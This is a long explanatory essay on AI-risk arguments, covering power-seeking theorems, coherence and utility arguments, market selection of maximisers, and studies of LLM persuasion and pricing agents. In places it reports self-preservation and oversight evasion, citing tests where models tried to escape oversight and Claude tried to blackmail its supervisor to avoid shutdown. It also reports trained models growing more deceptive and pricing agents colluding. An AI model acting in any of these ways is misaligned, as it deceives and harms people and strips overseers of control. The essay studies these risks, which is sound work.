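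It is also unclear whether people would survive. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne offer a simple model in which many powerful AI systems are safer than one. Suppose, for illustration, that each system has a 30% chance of sharing our values. If a single system is in charge, we have a 30% chance of survival. If a large number of systems bargain with one another, about 30% of them share our values and get about 30% of the resources, which is plenty to keep us alive.

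They give reasons why the model might fail. The systems might fight instead of bargaining, the hostile ones might find it easy to destroy us, or the ones on our side might be less capable. Replying to a critic who thought AI might leave people permanently poor, they ask why a struggle for resources that pushed people down to subsistence would stop there. This is a problem for Violet Hour's view that a future without maximisers would more likely be weird than fatal.

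### Do agents that maximise nothing still seek power?

Kokotajlo's remark that humans instrumentally converge raises the question of whether AI systems that aren't maximisers would too. The best-known mathematical results on power-seeking come from a 2021 paper by Alex Turner and colleagues. Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) explains these results before criticising what people conclude from them.

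The agent in the paper moves between states and earns a reward in each. Its power in a state s is

Power(s) = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)].

Here R(s) is the reward for being in state s now, and V(s) is the total reward the best possible behaviour would earn from there. The number γ, between 0 and 1, is higher for an agent that cares more about later rewards. E means the average over all the reward functions the agent might have.

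Suppose the reward in each state is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, and the agent is extremely patient. An agent that is shut down stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2. If it can instead move freely between two states, it can settle in the better one, so its power is 2/3. With three states, its power is 3/4. Turner and colleagues prove that, in a precise sense, states with more options give an agent more power under most ways of assigning the rewards. They also prove that the best behaviour tends to keep options open, so an agent that behaves this way will usually avoid shutdown.

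These agents are maximisers, because the proof is about optimal behaviour. But Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the result in 2022 to many agents that don't behave optimally. For example, an agent might pick at random among the outcomes it finds good enough. If this agent and a maximiser are each offered either a single outcome or a choice of three others, they will take the three equally often, because both have random goals.

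Thorstad accepts that power would help with many goals. But he argues that the case for catastrophe needs a much stronger claim, that a wide range of intelligent agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He concludes that none of the leading arguments establishes the stronger claim.

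In one objection, he replaces shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, it offers more options than anywhere else, so by Turner's theorem most agents will tend to go there. We could then deal with the threat by telling AI systems about Dreamland. If a sensible AI would instead notice that Dreamland's states are all much the same, then we can't infer much from the number of options about whether an AI would resist shutdown either.

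The theorems show that most ways of swapping an agent's rewards around favour keeping options open. Thorstad also objects that counting these swaps doesn't show how likely they are. He might value helping an old lady cross the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If those values were swapped, he would rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more swaps that would make him a criminal, but it doesn't make him more likely to become one.

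This is a convincing objection to using the theorems as forecasts, especially for an AI whose developers have trained it to hand over control. Thorstad's argument about the values AI systems will have is weaker. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It said no and gave good moral reasons. That shows the model could tell right from wrong in a conversation, but it is little evidence of what a much more capable agent would do with real power.

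Thorstad (2024) complains in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that many arguments treat AI as wise enough to overpower humanity but too foolish to respond to the reasons not to. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), reviewing the debate in *Artificial Intelligence*, discuss a similar view and answer that many people in history have threatened huge numbers of others without reconsidering their goals.

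Cappelen and colleagues also respond to another philosopher, Rory Svarc, whose objections are similar to Thorstad's. They point to tests in which AI models tried to escape oversight, and one in which Claude, Anthropic's model, tried to blackmail its supervisor to avoid being shut down. They add that an AI's circumstances might give it more reason to seek power than the theorems assume. If people keep replacing AI systems, taking the products of their work and frustrating their goals, those systems have more to gain from taking control. The damage that rivals could do helps restrain countries that seek power, but we might have no way to threaten a much more powerful AI.

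Even so, Cappelen and colleagues say the exact force of the argument is still under investigation, and they only need it to lower the chance that AI will share our goals by a few percentage points. They haven't shown, or claimed to show, that power-seeking is the normal result of intelligence.

Bales and colleagues suggest that both sides should focus more on the goals AI systems are likely to have, rather than on all possible goals. Some of the sceptical results assume that an AI's desires are random. Bales and colleagues add that AI systems could gain a lot of power without being far more intelligent than us. Software is easy to copy, so a huge number of systems could be powerful together, and people might hand power to them because they are useful.

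Thorstad's argument doesn't rule out the story of the good managers, because no AI in it has to seek power. Anyone who wants to dismiss the story needs a different argument, perhaps that people would notice what was happening and agree on rules in time.

### What this position concedes to Grace

People who hold this position can accept most of Grace's account of what AI systems might be like, including that a system could run Walmart and plan years ahead without having a utility function or wanting to conquer anything. They can also accept that the absence of maximisers is good news. *Another argument against utility-centric alignment paradigms* argues that many people arrived at extremely high estimates of the probability of doom when they could barely imagine advanced AI that wasn't like a paperclip maximiser. It argues that we might still lose control for other reasons, but that we should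 now be less afraid of extinction.

But they deny that a world full of such systems would stay much like ours. Grace's story describes how each AI behaves, but covers little of what happens when people keep giving AI harder objectives, or when AI systems do nearly all the work on which human influence depends. The supermarket's directors might test their manager thoroughly, correctly conclude that it is honest, obedient and unambitious, and still find ten years later that their decisions no longer made much difference.

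## Must capable agents come to have one fixed utility function?

Grace's Walmart system has goals but no utility function, and an AI that acts on a schema may not have one either. The coherence argument implies that such systems would come to have one as they became more capable. A capable enough agent would stop making choices that leave it worse off by its own standards, and its choices would then fit a utility function. If the argument is right, restrained AI managers may eventually become maximisers.

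### The utility theorem

The argument draws on a theorem that John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. It concerns choices between lotteries, meaning options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. Opening twenty new shops is a lottery in this sense, because demand might turn out strong or weak. The theorem involves four conditions on an agent's preferences:

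- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble between X and some other option Z to the same gamble with Y in place of X.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is good enough to beat Y, and another is bad enough to lose to Y.

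A theorist can represent an agent as maximising expected utility if, and only if, the agent's preferences meet all four conditions.

We can find the agent's utilities by offering it gambles. Suppose the best result for a supermarket chain is a profit of 15 million, which we give a utility of 1, and the worst is a loss of 5 million, which we give a utility of 0. We then vary the chances of these two results until the AI finds the gamble as good as a guaranteed profit of 4 million. If that happens at a 70% chance of the best result and a 30% chance of the worst, the guaranteed 4 million has a utility of 0.7. A plan with an even chance of 4 million or the worst result then has a utility of 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, so the AI should prefer it to a gamble with a 30% chance of the best result and a 70% chance of the worst.

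The theorem does not specify what the agent wants. An AI that wanted to close every shop could meet all four conditions. The theorem also does not show that an agent will lose anything by breaking the conditions, which needs to be argued separately.

### How inconsistent preferences lose money

Suppose the AI prefers bread supplier A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 1 dollar to switch to a supplier it prefers. It starts with A.

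| Trade | Supplier afterwards | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | A | 0 |
| Swap A for C | C | 1 |
| Swap C for B | B | 2 |
| Swap B for A | A | 3 |

The AI now has the supplier it started with and is 3 dollars poorer. It would accept the same trades again and lose another 3 dollars each time. Philosophers call this a money pump. According to Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a money pump only shows that preferences are irrational if the agent knew beforehand what choices it would face. Otherwise the agent might just have been unlucky.

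The best-known version for AI is Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), which uses pizza toppings as its example. Yudkowsky also argues that avoiding waste requires consistent exchange rates. He imagines a hospital administrator who has $100 million and cares only about saving as many lives as possible. If the administrator spends $1 million on a liver for one child but turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three people, he could save more lives with the same money. Once he can make no more such improvements, his choices look roughly as though he put one price on every life, even if he has never thought of a price or considers it taboo to do so.

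Attitudes to risk can also lead to losses. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million. But most also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. No utility function fits both preferences. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the preference for the certain million implies

U($1m) > 0.9 × U($5m),

while the other preference implies

0.45 × U($5m) > 0.5 × U($1m), or 0.9 × U($5m) > U($1m).

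Yudkowsky turns this into a money pump with a coin and a switch. If the coin lands heads, you win nothing. If it lands tails, the switch determines whether you get the certain million or the 90% chance of five million. Before the toss, you pay a penny to set the switch to the chance of five million. The coin lands tails, and because you could now have a million for certain, you pay another penny to switch back.

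You could also avoid the second payment by sticking to your original decision. You would then have paid one penny for the gamble you wanted, and your preferences still wouldn't fit any utility function. So an agent can sometimes stop losing money by keeping to a plan, without changing its preferences.

### Agents that can't rank everything

Yudkowsky described his examples as intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist, and referred readers to more advanced mathematics for the theorem itself. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley checked the theorems that people in AI safety usually cite and concluded that none of them proves that an agent without a utility function will be open to sure losses. Losses don't appear in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem or its relatives. Dutch book arguments show that a gambler with inconsistent probabilities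 can face a guaranteed loss, but they constrain beliefs rather than preferences. The complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky thought was the real argument, assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

Thornley concentrates on completeness. If you don't prefer either of two things, you might be indifferent between them, or you might be unable to rank them, which he calls a preferential gap. We can tell which by making one of them slightly better. If you are indifferent between two pots of $10, adding a dollar to one will make you prefer it. But if you can't choose between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album, adding a dollar to the egg probably won't make you prefer it.

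Suppose the supermarket AI has a gap between two sites for a new shop. One is near a school and would bring in more money. The other is near a hospital, where people badly need somewhere to buy food. The AI would rather rent the school site for 100,000 a year than for 101,000, but neither rent makes it prefer one site to the other. Someone could exploit this in two steps:

1. The AI holds an offer of the school site at 100,000 and swaps it for the hospital site.
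2. It then swaps the hospital site for the school site at 101,000.

Neither swap goes against its preferences, but it ends up paying 1,000 a year more for a site it could already have had.

Thornley points out that the AI doesn't have to make both swaps. It could refuse any option that it considers worse than one it has already turned down. Having given up the school site at 100,000, it would refuse the same site at 101,000 and keep the hospital site. It still has no utility function. Such a function would have to give the hospital site the same number as the school site at either rent, because the AI has no preference between the two sites at those rents, but it would also have to give the school site a higher number at the lower rent.

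Thornley argues that the policy protects an agent from every money pump of this kind, and never makes it act against its preferences if it knows what offers are coming and can predict its own later choices. Such an agent moves on from an offer only if at least one later option is no worse than anything it is giving up, so it can choose that option when it comes. His argument also affects the other conditions in the theorem, because Gustafsson's money-pump arguments for them assume completeness.

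### Does the policy really protect the agent?

In a discussion below *There are no coherence theorems*, Rohin Shah objected that nobody expects an English summary of a theorem to list every assumption. He gave a short proof that if an agent puts a price on every possible switch and no one can money-pump it, its preferences can't be circular. Thornley replied that the proof rules out circular preferences but doesn't establish the stronger form of transitivity that the utility theorem needs. By the end they agreed on the facts and disagreed only about whether other people had been making a serious mistake.

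In practice, an AI running a supermarket doesn't know what offers are coming. It might give up the school site for the hospital site, and the hospital might then withdraw from the deal, leaving only the school site at 101,000 and a flooded car park. The policy forbids the school site, so a sensible AI would break the policy and take it. Thornley would say that the AI's ignorance caused this loss, not its preferences. That is a good answer to whether incomplete preferences are irrational, but a weaker one to whether AI systems will keep them, because training that rewards profit penalises a loss whatever caused it.

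The policy also relies on memory, so if one copy of the AI turns down the school site and another handles the next offer, they will need to share records. The AI's preferences still contain gaps, but its choices will show fewer of them as it turns down more options. For example, once it has given up the cheap school site for the hospital site, it acts as though the hospital site were better than the expensive school site. Someone watching a single long negotiation might be unable to tell it from a maximiser. But in another negotiation it could start with the hospital site and give it up for the school site, which an agent with a strict preference for the hospital site wouldn't do.

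Uncertainty raises a deeper problem. Suppose a coin toss has decided which of two sealed envelopes contains the lease for the school site and which contains the lease for the hospital site. Someone then adds 1,000 to the left envelope. The left envelope now seems better, because each is equally likely to contain either lease and the left one has the extra 1,000. But if the AI could see inside both envelopes, it wouldn't prefer the left one, whichever lease it contained, because an extra 1,000 isn't enough to make the AI prefer either lease to the other.

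Under the Never Worse Principle, an agent should not rank one option below another if the first never does worse. In this case, the principle would stop the AI from preferring the left envelope. Doody argues in *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* that any plausible decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences will violate transitivity if it obeys this principle. That would undermine Thornley's guarantee, which assumes the agent's strict preferences are transitive. An AI could avoid the problem by rejecting the principle and taking the left envelope for the extra money.

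Thornley's main claim, that an agent can avoid a sure loss without being able to rank all its options, still holds despite these replies. But an AI with gaps in its preferences has to remember more and plan more carefully than one without them, so any pressure to simplify its decisions would also be pressure to close those gaps.

### Any behaviour fits some utility function

Even if every capable agent did end up with a utility function, we might learn very little from that. As Shah's objection and the twitching creature showed, any behaviour fits some utility function, because the function can assign a 1 to whatever the agent does.

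The objection also applies to money pumps. In an example from AI Impacts, you pay to fly to Paris and then pay to fly home. The airline could claim to have money-pumped you, but you wanted to visit Paris. Similarly, the AI that paid 3 dollars to end up with its original bread supplier may have wanted its customers to try three kinds of bread. We can call its trades wasteful only if we already know it cares about which supplier it ends up with and how much money it has left.

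Developers can supply this missing assumption. If they reward an AI only for the chain's year-end profit, training will discourage it from paying to end up back where it started, because that lowers profit. Its choices will then become more consistent as ways of making money. Shah accepts that there are plausible reasons to expect AI to be goal-directed, but argues that they have to come from somewhere other than the theorems.

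*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, accepts his reasoning but suggests a way to make coherence more informative. If treating a system as a maximiser helps us predict what it does, the system will also seem goal-directed. Shah's function doesn't help, because we would need to know everything the agent does before we could write the function down. "Maximise profit" is a goal we can write down without knowing all that. If it lets us predict how the supermarket AI will respond to its first strike, the AI will seem goal-directed, which is worrying.

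### Coherence as a force

Although Grace doubts that AI systems will be maximisers, she defended coherence arguments against Shah in a 2021 essay for AI Impacts. She argued that coherence can make some kinds of behaviour more likely without ruling any out. She also distinguished between appearing consistent and being consistent internally.

Her example is an assistant that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership with extra morning classes, then saves $1 by agreeing that the owner will go only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week for less access than the original $5 membership gave. We could invent a utility function that favours this exact series of purchases. But if the assistant actually has separate preferences for gym access, better memberships and saving money, and weighs them differently each time, its preference for saving money gives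 it a reason to change how it weighs them.

Grace compares this with two parked cars. The couple in one are happy to sit there, while the couple in the other are arguing about whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. We expect the second car to drive off once the couple resolve their argument. An AI with conflicting preferences may also start to behave differently once it resolves the conflict, even if its earlier behaviour fitted some utility function perfectly.

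An AI might become more coherent by changing itself, or because its makers design or train it to waste less. Coherent systems might also outcompete others. In each case, Grace expects the result to resemble the original system with less internal conflict. For example, someone who sometimes trades ten blue balls for a red one and sometimes fifteen will probably settle on a rate in between, and is unlikely to develop a sudden, unrelated desire. The new version will usually pursue its goals more effectively because it wastes less. Grace compares the original system to a company that keeps switching between three chief executives who undo each other's work.

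By 2022, Grace had become more interested in how a system's attempts to fix itself could fail. Grace gives the example of an agent with these preferences among fruit:

apples > bananas = oranges > pears > apples.

It notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse. To fix this, it lowers the value of oranges to match that of pears. Its preferences are now

apples > bananas > oranges = pears > apples.

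The agent's preferences are still circular. If it pays a dollar for each strict improvement and makes equal swaps for free, a full round costs it $3, the same as before the change. Deciding that apples were better than pears would have broken the circle, but the agent considered only the conflict it had noticed.

Grace suspects that such failures are less common than real improvements, but she doesn't know. The example is more convincing for an AI that modifies itself than for one in training. A training process that measured the agent's losses would record the same $3 loss after the change, so it would give the agent no extra reward and keep trying other changes.

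It isn't clear how strong this force is. Grace notes that humans haven't become coherent in hundreds of thousands of years, and still make inconsistent choices about the gambles on $1 million and $5 million. She adds that this may be a poor guide to AI, since computers have quickly done things that took evolution far longer. Ngo commented on her AI Impacts essay that it didn't address his main concern about the original coherence arguments. Grace also admits that it is hard to say what inside a creature counts as a preference rather than a tendency to behave in a certain way.

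### Are language models becoming more consistent?

*Utility Engineering* (2025) tested whether language models' preferences become more coherent as the models get larger. The researchers asked models which of two possible states of the world they preferred, and varied how they presented each pair. For random sets of three states, they then calculated how likely the preferences were to be circular, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

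If a model chose at random between each pair, its choices would form a circle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns are circles. For the largest models the figure was below 1%. Larger models also expressed their preferences more decisively and more consistently when the researchers varied the comparison. The researchers also fitted a utility function to each model's preferences, and it predicted the preferences of larger models more accurately.

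This is good evidence that larger models rank outcomes more consistently, at least when asked to. But a hundred outcomes contain 161,700 sets of three, so even if only 1% of these formed circles, there would be about 1,600 ways to set up a money pump. The test for circles also doesn't detect preferential gaps. To find those, researchers would have to take pairs that a model is undecided about, make one outcome slightly better, and see whether the model now prefers it.

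More importantly, both sides of the debate could have predicted the result. An AI with a good professional schema should consistently rank honest accounts above slightly flattering ones, and slightly flattering ones above fraud. An AI that maximises a utility function with a large penalty for dishonesty should do the same. A consistent ranking therefore doesn't show whether the AI searches for the highest-ranked plan when it works.

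For that reason, some of the best evidence may come from how AI systems fail. Suppose a shop needs 100 cartons of milk a day. One AI always orders 120. Another orders 80 on half the days and 120 on the rest, with no pattern. Both are always wrong by 20 cartons, but statisticians would divide their errors differently, using the formula

average squared error = (average error)² + variance.

This is 20² + 0 = 400 for the AI that always orders 120, and 0² + 400 = 400 for the erratic one. The steady AI might have a wrong target, such as never running out of milk, which it would presumably keep pursuing in other shops. The erratic AI's mistakes, taken together, don't serve any goal.

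How erratic a model's mistakes are is a separate question from how consistent its stated preferences are. An AI could rank a hundred outcomes without any circular preferences and still lose track of its plan halfway through a week's orders. As models grow, their stated preferences could become more consistent while their mistakes become more erratic. The catastrophe argument depends on an AI that acts systematically over long periods, so evidence about mistakes on long tasks would bear on it more directly than a survey of the AI's preferences.

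### Could a role-bound manager be coherent and safe?

AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) concludes that advanced AI faces some pressure to become more coherent but won't necessarily do so. That seems right, and the pressure is probably stronger where training rewards results. But how this pressure affects a role depends on what the role contains.

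Suppose the supermarket AI has a patchy professional schema. It turns down a gain of 5 million because it would have to mislead a supplier, but it misleads a landlord to gain 1 million. If it considers the two lies equally bad, it has missed out on 4 million, since it could have told the supplier the lie instead of the landlord. It could become consistent in three ways.

| What the AI treats a lie as costing | Lies told | Gain in millions |
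|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 million | 2 | 6 |
| Between 1 and 5 million | 1 | 5 |
| More than 5 million | 0 | 0 |

All three versions have coherent preferences, so money-pump arguments give no reason to prefer one over another. The honest version gives up 6 million because it cares more about telling the truth, so it isn't wasting the money. Becoming cleverer would give it no more reason to abandon honesty than it would give the dishonest version to become honest.

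An absolute rule is harder to reconcile with the theorem. Suppose an AI refuses to accept even the tiniest risk of committing fraud by mistake, whatever it could gain. This breaks the continuity condition, and taken literally it would stop the AI from filing any accounts at all. A very large finite penalty works better. If a modest profit has a utility of 50, a large one 100 and fraud −10,000, the AI will risk fraud for the large profit only when the probability q satisfies

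(1 − q) × 100 − q × 10,000 > 50, or q < 0.5%.

If that is still too much risk, its developers can try to train in a larger penalty.

In the same way, an AI could coherently give up control if it cared more about obeying a dismissal than about anything it could achieve by staying. A preferential gap between staying and being replaced might also help. If the AI were merely indifferent between the two, a slightly better offer would give it a reason to interfere, but with a wide enough gap the offer would make no difference.

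So an AI manager could in principle be coherent, highly capable and safe. But a developer who rewards profit alone penalises honesty that costs money, as well as the waste that money pumps penalise. Of the AIs in the table, such a developer would favour the one that tells two lies.

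## Does market competition favour maximisers?

An owner might be willing to lose the 6 million that an honest AI manager gives up. But a rival chain could choose the manager that tells both lies, use the extra money to lower prices, and take the honest chain's customers. If this happened in every industry, honest AI managers would become rare even if most owners wanted them.

Economists have argued about a similar problem since the 1950s. Their theories usually assume that firms maximise profit, although real managers rarely do the necessary calculations. Some economists hoped that competition would make the assumption true by removing the firms that didn't maximise profit.

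### Surviving without maximising

Alchian (1950) argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* that markets select firms by their results. Profitable firms survive and firms that keep losing money disappear, whatever their managers were thinking. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. Soon the only people still driving are on that road, and they may look wise even though they chose it by luck.

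A firm only needs to make some profit to survive, and whether it does depends on how good its actual competitors are. Alchian wrote that "even in a world of stupid men there would still be profits." Suppose a supermarket chain makes a profit of 3% of sales, and its AI manager gives up 1% of sales by being honest. The chain still makes 2% and survives. But if ruthless rivals cut their prices by 2.5% and the chain has to match them, it starts to lose money.

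Alchian added that how common a behaviour becomes also depends on how often people try it. If nobody builds an AI that maximises profit, the market can't select one.

In 1953 Milton Friedman went further, arguing that natural selection among firms helped to justify treating them all as profit maximisers (quoted in Blume and Easley 2007, *Market Competition and Selection*). The economist Sidney Winter examined this claim in his 1964 dissertation, using simple models of an evolving industry. He recalls in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* (2016) that Friedman's conclusion depended on several assumptions Friedman hadn't mentioned.

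One of Winter's objections was that if a firm does well through luck or habit, its rivals may not know what to imitate. Even a shop's manager may not know why it does well. This objection is much weaker for AI, because a company can copy an entire model without understanding any of its habits.

Herbert Simon, another economist, doubted that people usually look for the best option. He thought they decide what would be good enough and take the first option that meets that standard, which he called satisficing. A schema that ends the search once a decent plan turns up does much the same. But Simon expected the standard to rise when good options are easy to find and fall when they are scarce. If every rival keeps improving, a plan that was good enough last year may bankrupt the chain this year, and a satisficer will have to search almost as hard as a maximiser. It could still raise its standard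 for profit without lowering its standard of honesty.

### Why the highest average can lose

When results are uncertain, the plan with the highest expected profit may be a poor way to stay in business. Suppose there are three firms. In each period, the first grows by 3% for certain. The second bets everything it has, and the bet multiplies its wealth by either 1.8 or 0.4 with equal chances, an average of 1.1. The third makes the same bet with 15% of its wealth and puts the rest into safe growth.

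| Policy | Mean wealth after 20 periods | Median wealth after 20 periods |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the safe 3% | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Always bet everything | 6.7 | 0.04 |
| Bet 15% each time | 2.2 | 2.0 |

All three firms start with a wealth of 1. A win and a loss together multiply the gambler's wealth by 1.8 × 0.4 = 0.72, so ten of each leave it with 0.72¹⁰, or about 0.04. The gambler's mean wealth is high only because a few very lucky runs produce enormous firms. The gambler has a 13% chance of being richer than the safe firm after 20 periods, and about a 0.6% chance after 100.

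A large group of reckless firms does better than a single one. If 1,000 of them bet independently, a few will probably be very lucky, and after 20 periods the group will own, on average, 3.7 times as much as 1,000 safe firms. So for a while reckless firms could own most of the money even though most of them had failed. But copies of the same AI might all make the same bet at the same time, and then they would win or lose together.

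Selection may therefore favour an AI that maximises long-run growth, but it need not favour one that maximises expected profit. Betting about 15% follows the Kelly rule, which makes wealth grow as fast as possible in the long run. An agent whose utility is the logarithm of its wealth would bet the same share. Blume and Easley proved in 1992 that if one investor's rule gives it a higher expected growth rate of wealth share than any other investor's, that investor eventually owns everything in the market.

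This gives some support to the view that maximisers win, but a manager who doesn't calculate a logarithm and just has a habit of never risking more than about a seventh of the firm would do almost exactly as well. Competitive pressure can also be weak. In the example, the Kelly firm's typical lead over the safe firm takes about 140 periods to double.

### Profit maximisers that go bankrupt

*Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (Dutta and Radner, 1999) models a firm whose earnings vary randomly and which goes bankrupt if its capital runs out. Extra capital brings diminishing returns. Profit means everything that investors expect to receive from the firm over time, with later payments counting for less.

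A firm that maximises profit in this sense lets its reserves grow to a certain level and pays out everything above it, because investors would rather have the money now. Since its reserves are capped, a long run of losses will eventually wipe them out. Firms that pay out less and keep building up their reserves have some chance of surviving forever. After a long time, nearly all the surviving firms are ones that didn't maximise profit.

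Suppose a firm earns 1 million a year on average, with a standard deviation of 3 million, and investors discount future payments by 5% a year. A profit maximiser would keep up to about 12 million in reserve. If it started with that much, it would go bankrupt after 48 years on average. A cautious firm that starts with the same reserve and pays out a steady 0.8 million a year has a 41% chance of never going bankrupt, but its payments to investors are worth 12.6 million in today's money, compared with 20 million from the maximiser.

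This result counts against the idea that markets select profit maximisers, but it isn't very reassuring about AI. The firms that last hold on to resources and put their own survival ahead of their investors' income. Dutta and Radner also point out that these firms may be maximising something else, such as their chance of survival. An AI that did this would have one of the motives that instrumental convergence predicts.

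The winners change again under other assumptions. These are some of the results in Blume and Easley's survey:

| Assumptions | Who survives |
|---|---|
| Prices are fixed, all firms have the same technology, and they grow by reinvesting their earnings | Profit maximisers |
| Firms reinvest their earnings, but prices change as some firms grow and others shrink | Only profit maximisers if the market settles down, but it may never do so, and inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones |
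| Investors maximise expected utility, are equally patient and can trade on every possible event | Investors with the most accurate beliefs, whatever their attitude to risk |
| The same investors can't trade on every possible event | Sometimes investors with false beliefs |

None of these models includes lying, loyalty or any other part of a role. A role affects their results only through its effect on money, so we can't use them to predict whether honest managers would survive until we know how much money honesty costs.

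### Copying and speed

Investors must also be willing to fund a firm whose manager doesn't maximise. Dutta and Radner show that they often will be, as long as some firms have better opportunities than others. Suppose a supermarket chain could earn its investors up to 12% a year, while the going rate is 8%. Its manager can give up to 4 percentage points of return for the sake of honesty, or anything else, and still attract investors.

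But if anyone could instantly set up unlimited copies of the chain, investors would fund copies that earned the full 12%. The going rate would rise to 12%, and the honest manager would have no return above that rate to give up. According to Dutta and Radner, the argument for market selection works only in this case. If copying takes any time at all, some firms that don't maximise will still find funding.

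AI moves the economy closer to that case, though not all the way. A rival that gets hold of the model can copy a chain's AI manager in minutes, but it can't copy the chain's warehouses or its site next to the railway station. Online businesses have fewer such advantages, so honest managers of advertising agencies might be in more danger than honest managers of supermarkets.

The speed of competition also affects how long people have to respond. Suppose honest firms grow by 5% in each round of business and ruthless firms by 6%, and each group starts with half the market. After 20 rounds the ruthless firms have 55% of it, and after 100 rounds they have 72%. If a round takes a year, people have decades to notice and change the law, but if AI systems complete a round in a month, the ruthless firms reach 72% in a little over eight years.

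### Training models to win customers

Competition could also change AI managers without replacing them. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested this by training two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. In the sales version, a model wrote two pitches for a product listed on Amazon, and 20 customers simulated by another language model chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the pitch that most customers preferred. A second method also trained the model to predict what the customers thought of each pitch.

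They did the same with campaign messages for election candidates and with social media posts about news stories. Another model, GPT-4o, then checked new messages for false or harmful content. The table shows the results of the second method, with wins measured against the same model before training.

| Task and model | Contests won | False content before training | False content after training |
|---|---|---|---|
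| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |

Falsehoods became more common in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to be truthful. Real people, as well as simulated customers, favoured the trained Llama model's pitches, preferring them in 520 of 925 paired comparisons.

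The paper's summary makes the sales result look worse than it was. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The method that raised sales by 6.3% raised deceptive marketing by 5.7%. Even the 14% rise only took deceptive pitches from 2.28% to 2.60% of the total, although a company that sent a million pitches would send 3,200 more deceptive ones.

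It is also unclear how much of the change competition caused. Qwen's pitches became more deceptive while winning hardly any more customers, so the customers may not have been rewarding deception. Training the same models on pitches chosen at random would show whether further training of any kind has this effect.

Even so, the experiment points to a problem for Violet Hour's argument. Rewarding popular messages shifted the models' habits and made them less honest, even though nobody had set out to build a maximiser. Similarly, a supermarket chain could buy an AI with a good professional schema and gradually erode its professionalism by repeatedly retraining it on whatever sold best.

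### AI systems that set prices

When shops sell identical goods and every customer buys from the cheapest, competition should push prices down to roughly what the goods cost the shops. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) first tested this with seven standard learning algorithms, pairing each with itself and with every other. After ten million rounds, 25 of the 28 pairs were near the competitive price.

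Language models set prices differently depending on how the researchers set them up. In one arrangement, each agent saw a full record of recent prices, including its rival's, and chose a single price every round. Two of these agents could keep prices well above the competitive level. In another, each agent saw only a summary of past results and, every 25 rounds, assigned new probabilities to a range of prices. Two of these agents moved towards the competitive price. When the researchers paired agents from different arrangements, one sometimes kept its price high while the other regularly undercut it, and both prices stayed above cost.

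*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) explains that Fish and colleagues had earlier asked whether LLM pricing agents would reach high prices without anyone intending it. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes another experiment, in which profit-seeking firms run by language models divided a market among themselves without communicating.

A simple example shows why two shops might avoid a price war. Suppose a carton of milk costs them 1.00 each, and customers will buy 1,000 cartons a day at any price up to 1.50. If both shops charge 1.50, each makes 250 a day. If one cuts its price to 1.49, it makes 490 that day, but the other shop then responds by selling at cost and neither makes anything afterwards. If a shop values each day's profit at δ times the previous day's, keeping the price high is better when

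250 ÷ (1 − δ) > 490, or δ > 0.49.

Any reasonably patient shop will therefore keep its price unchanged. But *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) finds that high prices are harder to sustain when some firms are less patient than others. Collusion is also harder with more firms, according to research reviewed in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026). One of the reviewed studies found that where two German petrol stations competed locally, profit margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had.

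High prices hurt shoppers, but they also weaken the pressure on honest managers. A chain with a profit margin of 10% can give up far more profit to stay honest than one with a margin of 3%. If AI systems mostly avoid price wars, prices will stay higher and ruthless managers will find it harder to drive out honest ones.

### Reputation, law and insurance

Customers can punish dishonest firms by leaving, but lying can still be profitable. Suppose an AI manager's lies earn its chain 2 million a year, with a 5% chance each year of a scandal that costs the chain 30 million. The expected cost is 1.5 million a year, so the chain gains 500,000 a year on average by lying.

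Copying the same AI manager across many businesses could make this punishment much stronger. If 50 chains use the same manager and each has an independent 5% chance of being caught in the first year, there is a 92% chance that at least one will be. If customers then stop trusting every shop that uses the model, dishonesty becomes a bad strategy for all 50 chains. But this only works if customers know which AI runs each shop and can shop elsewhere.

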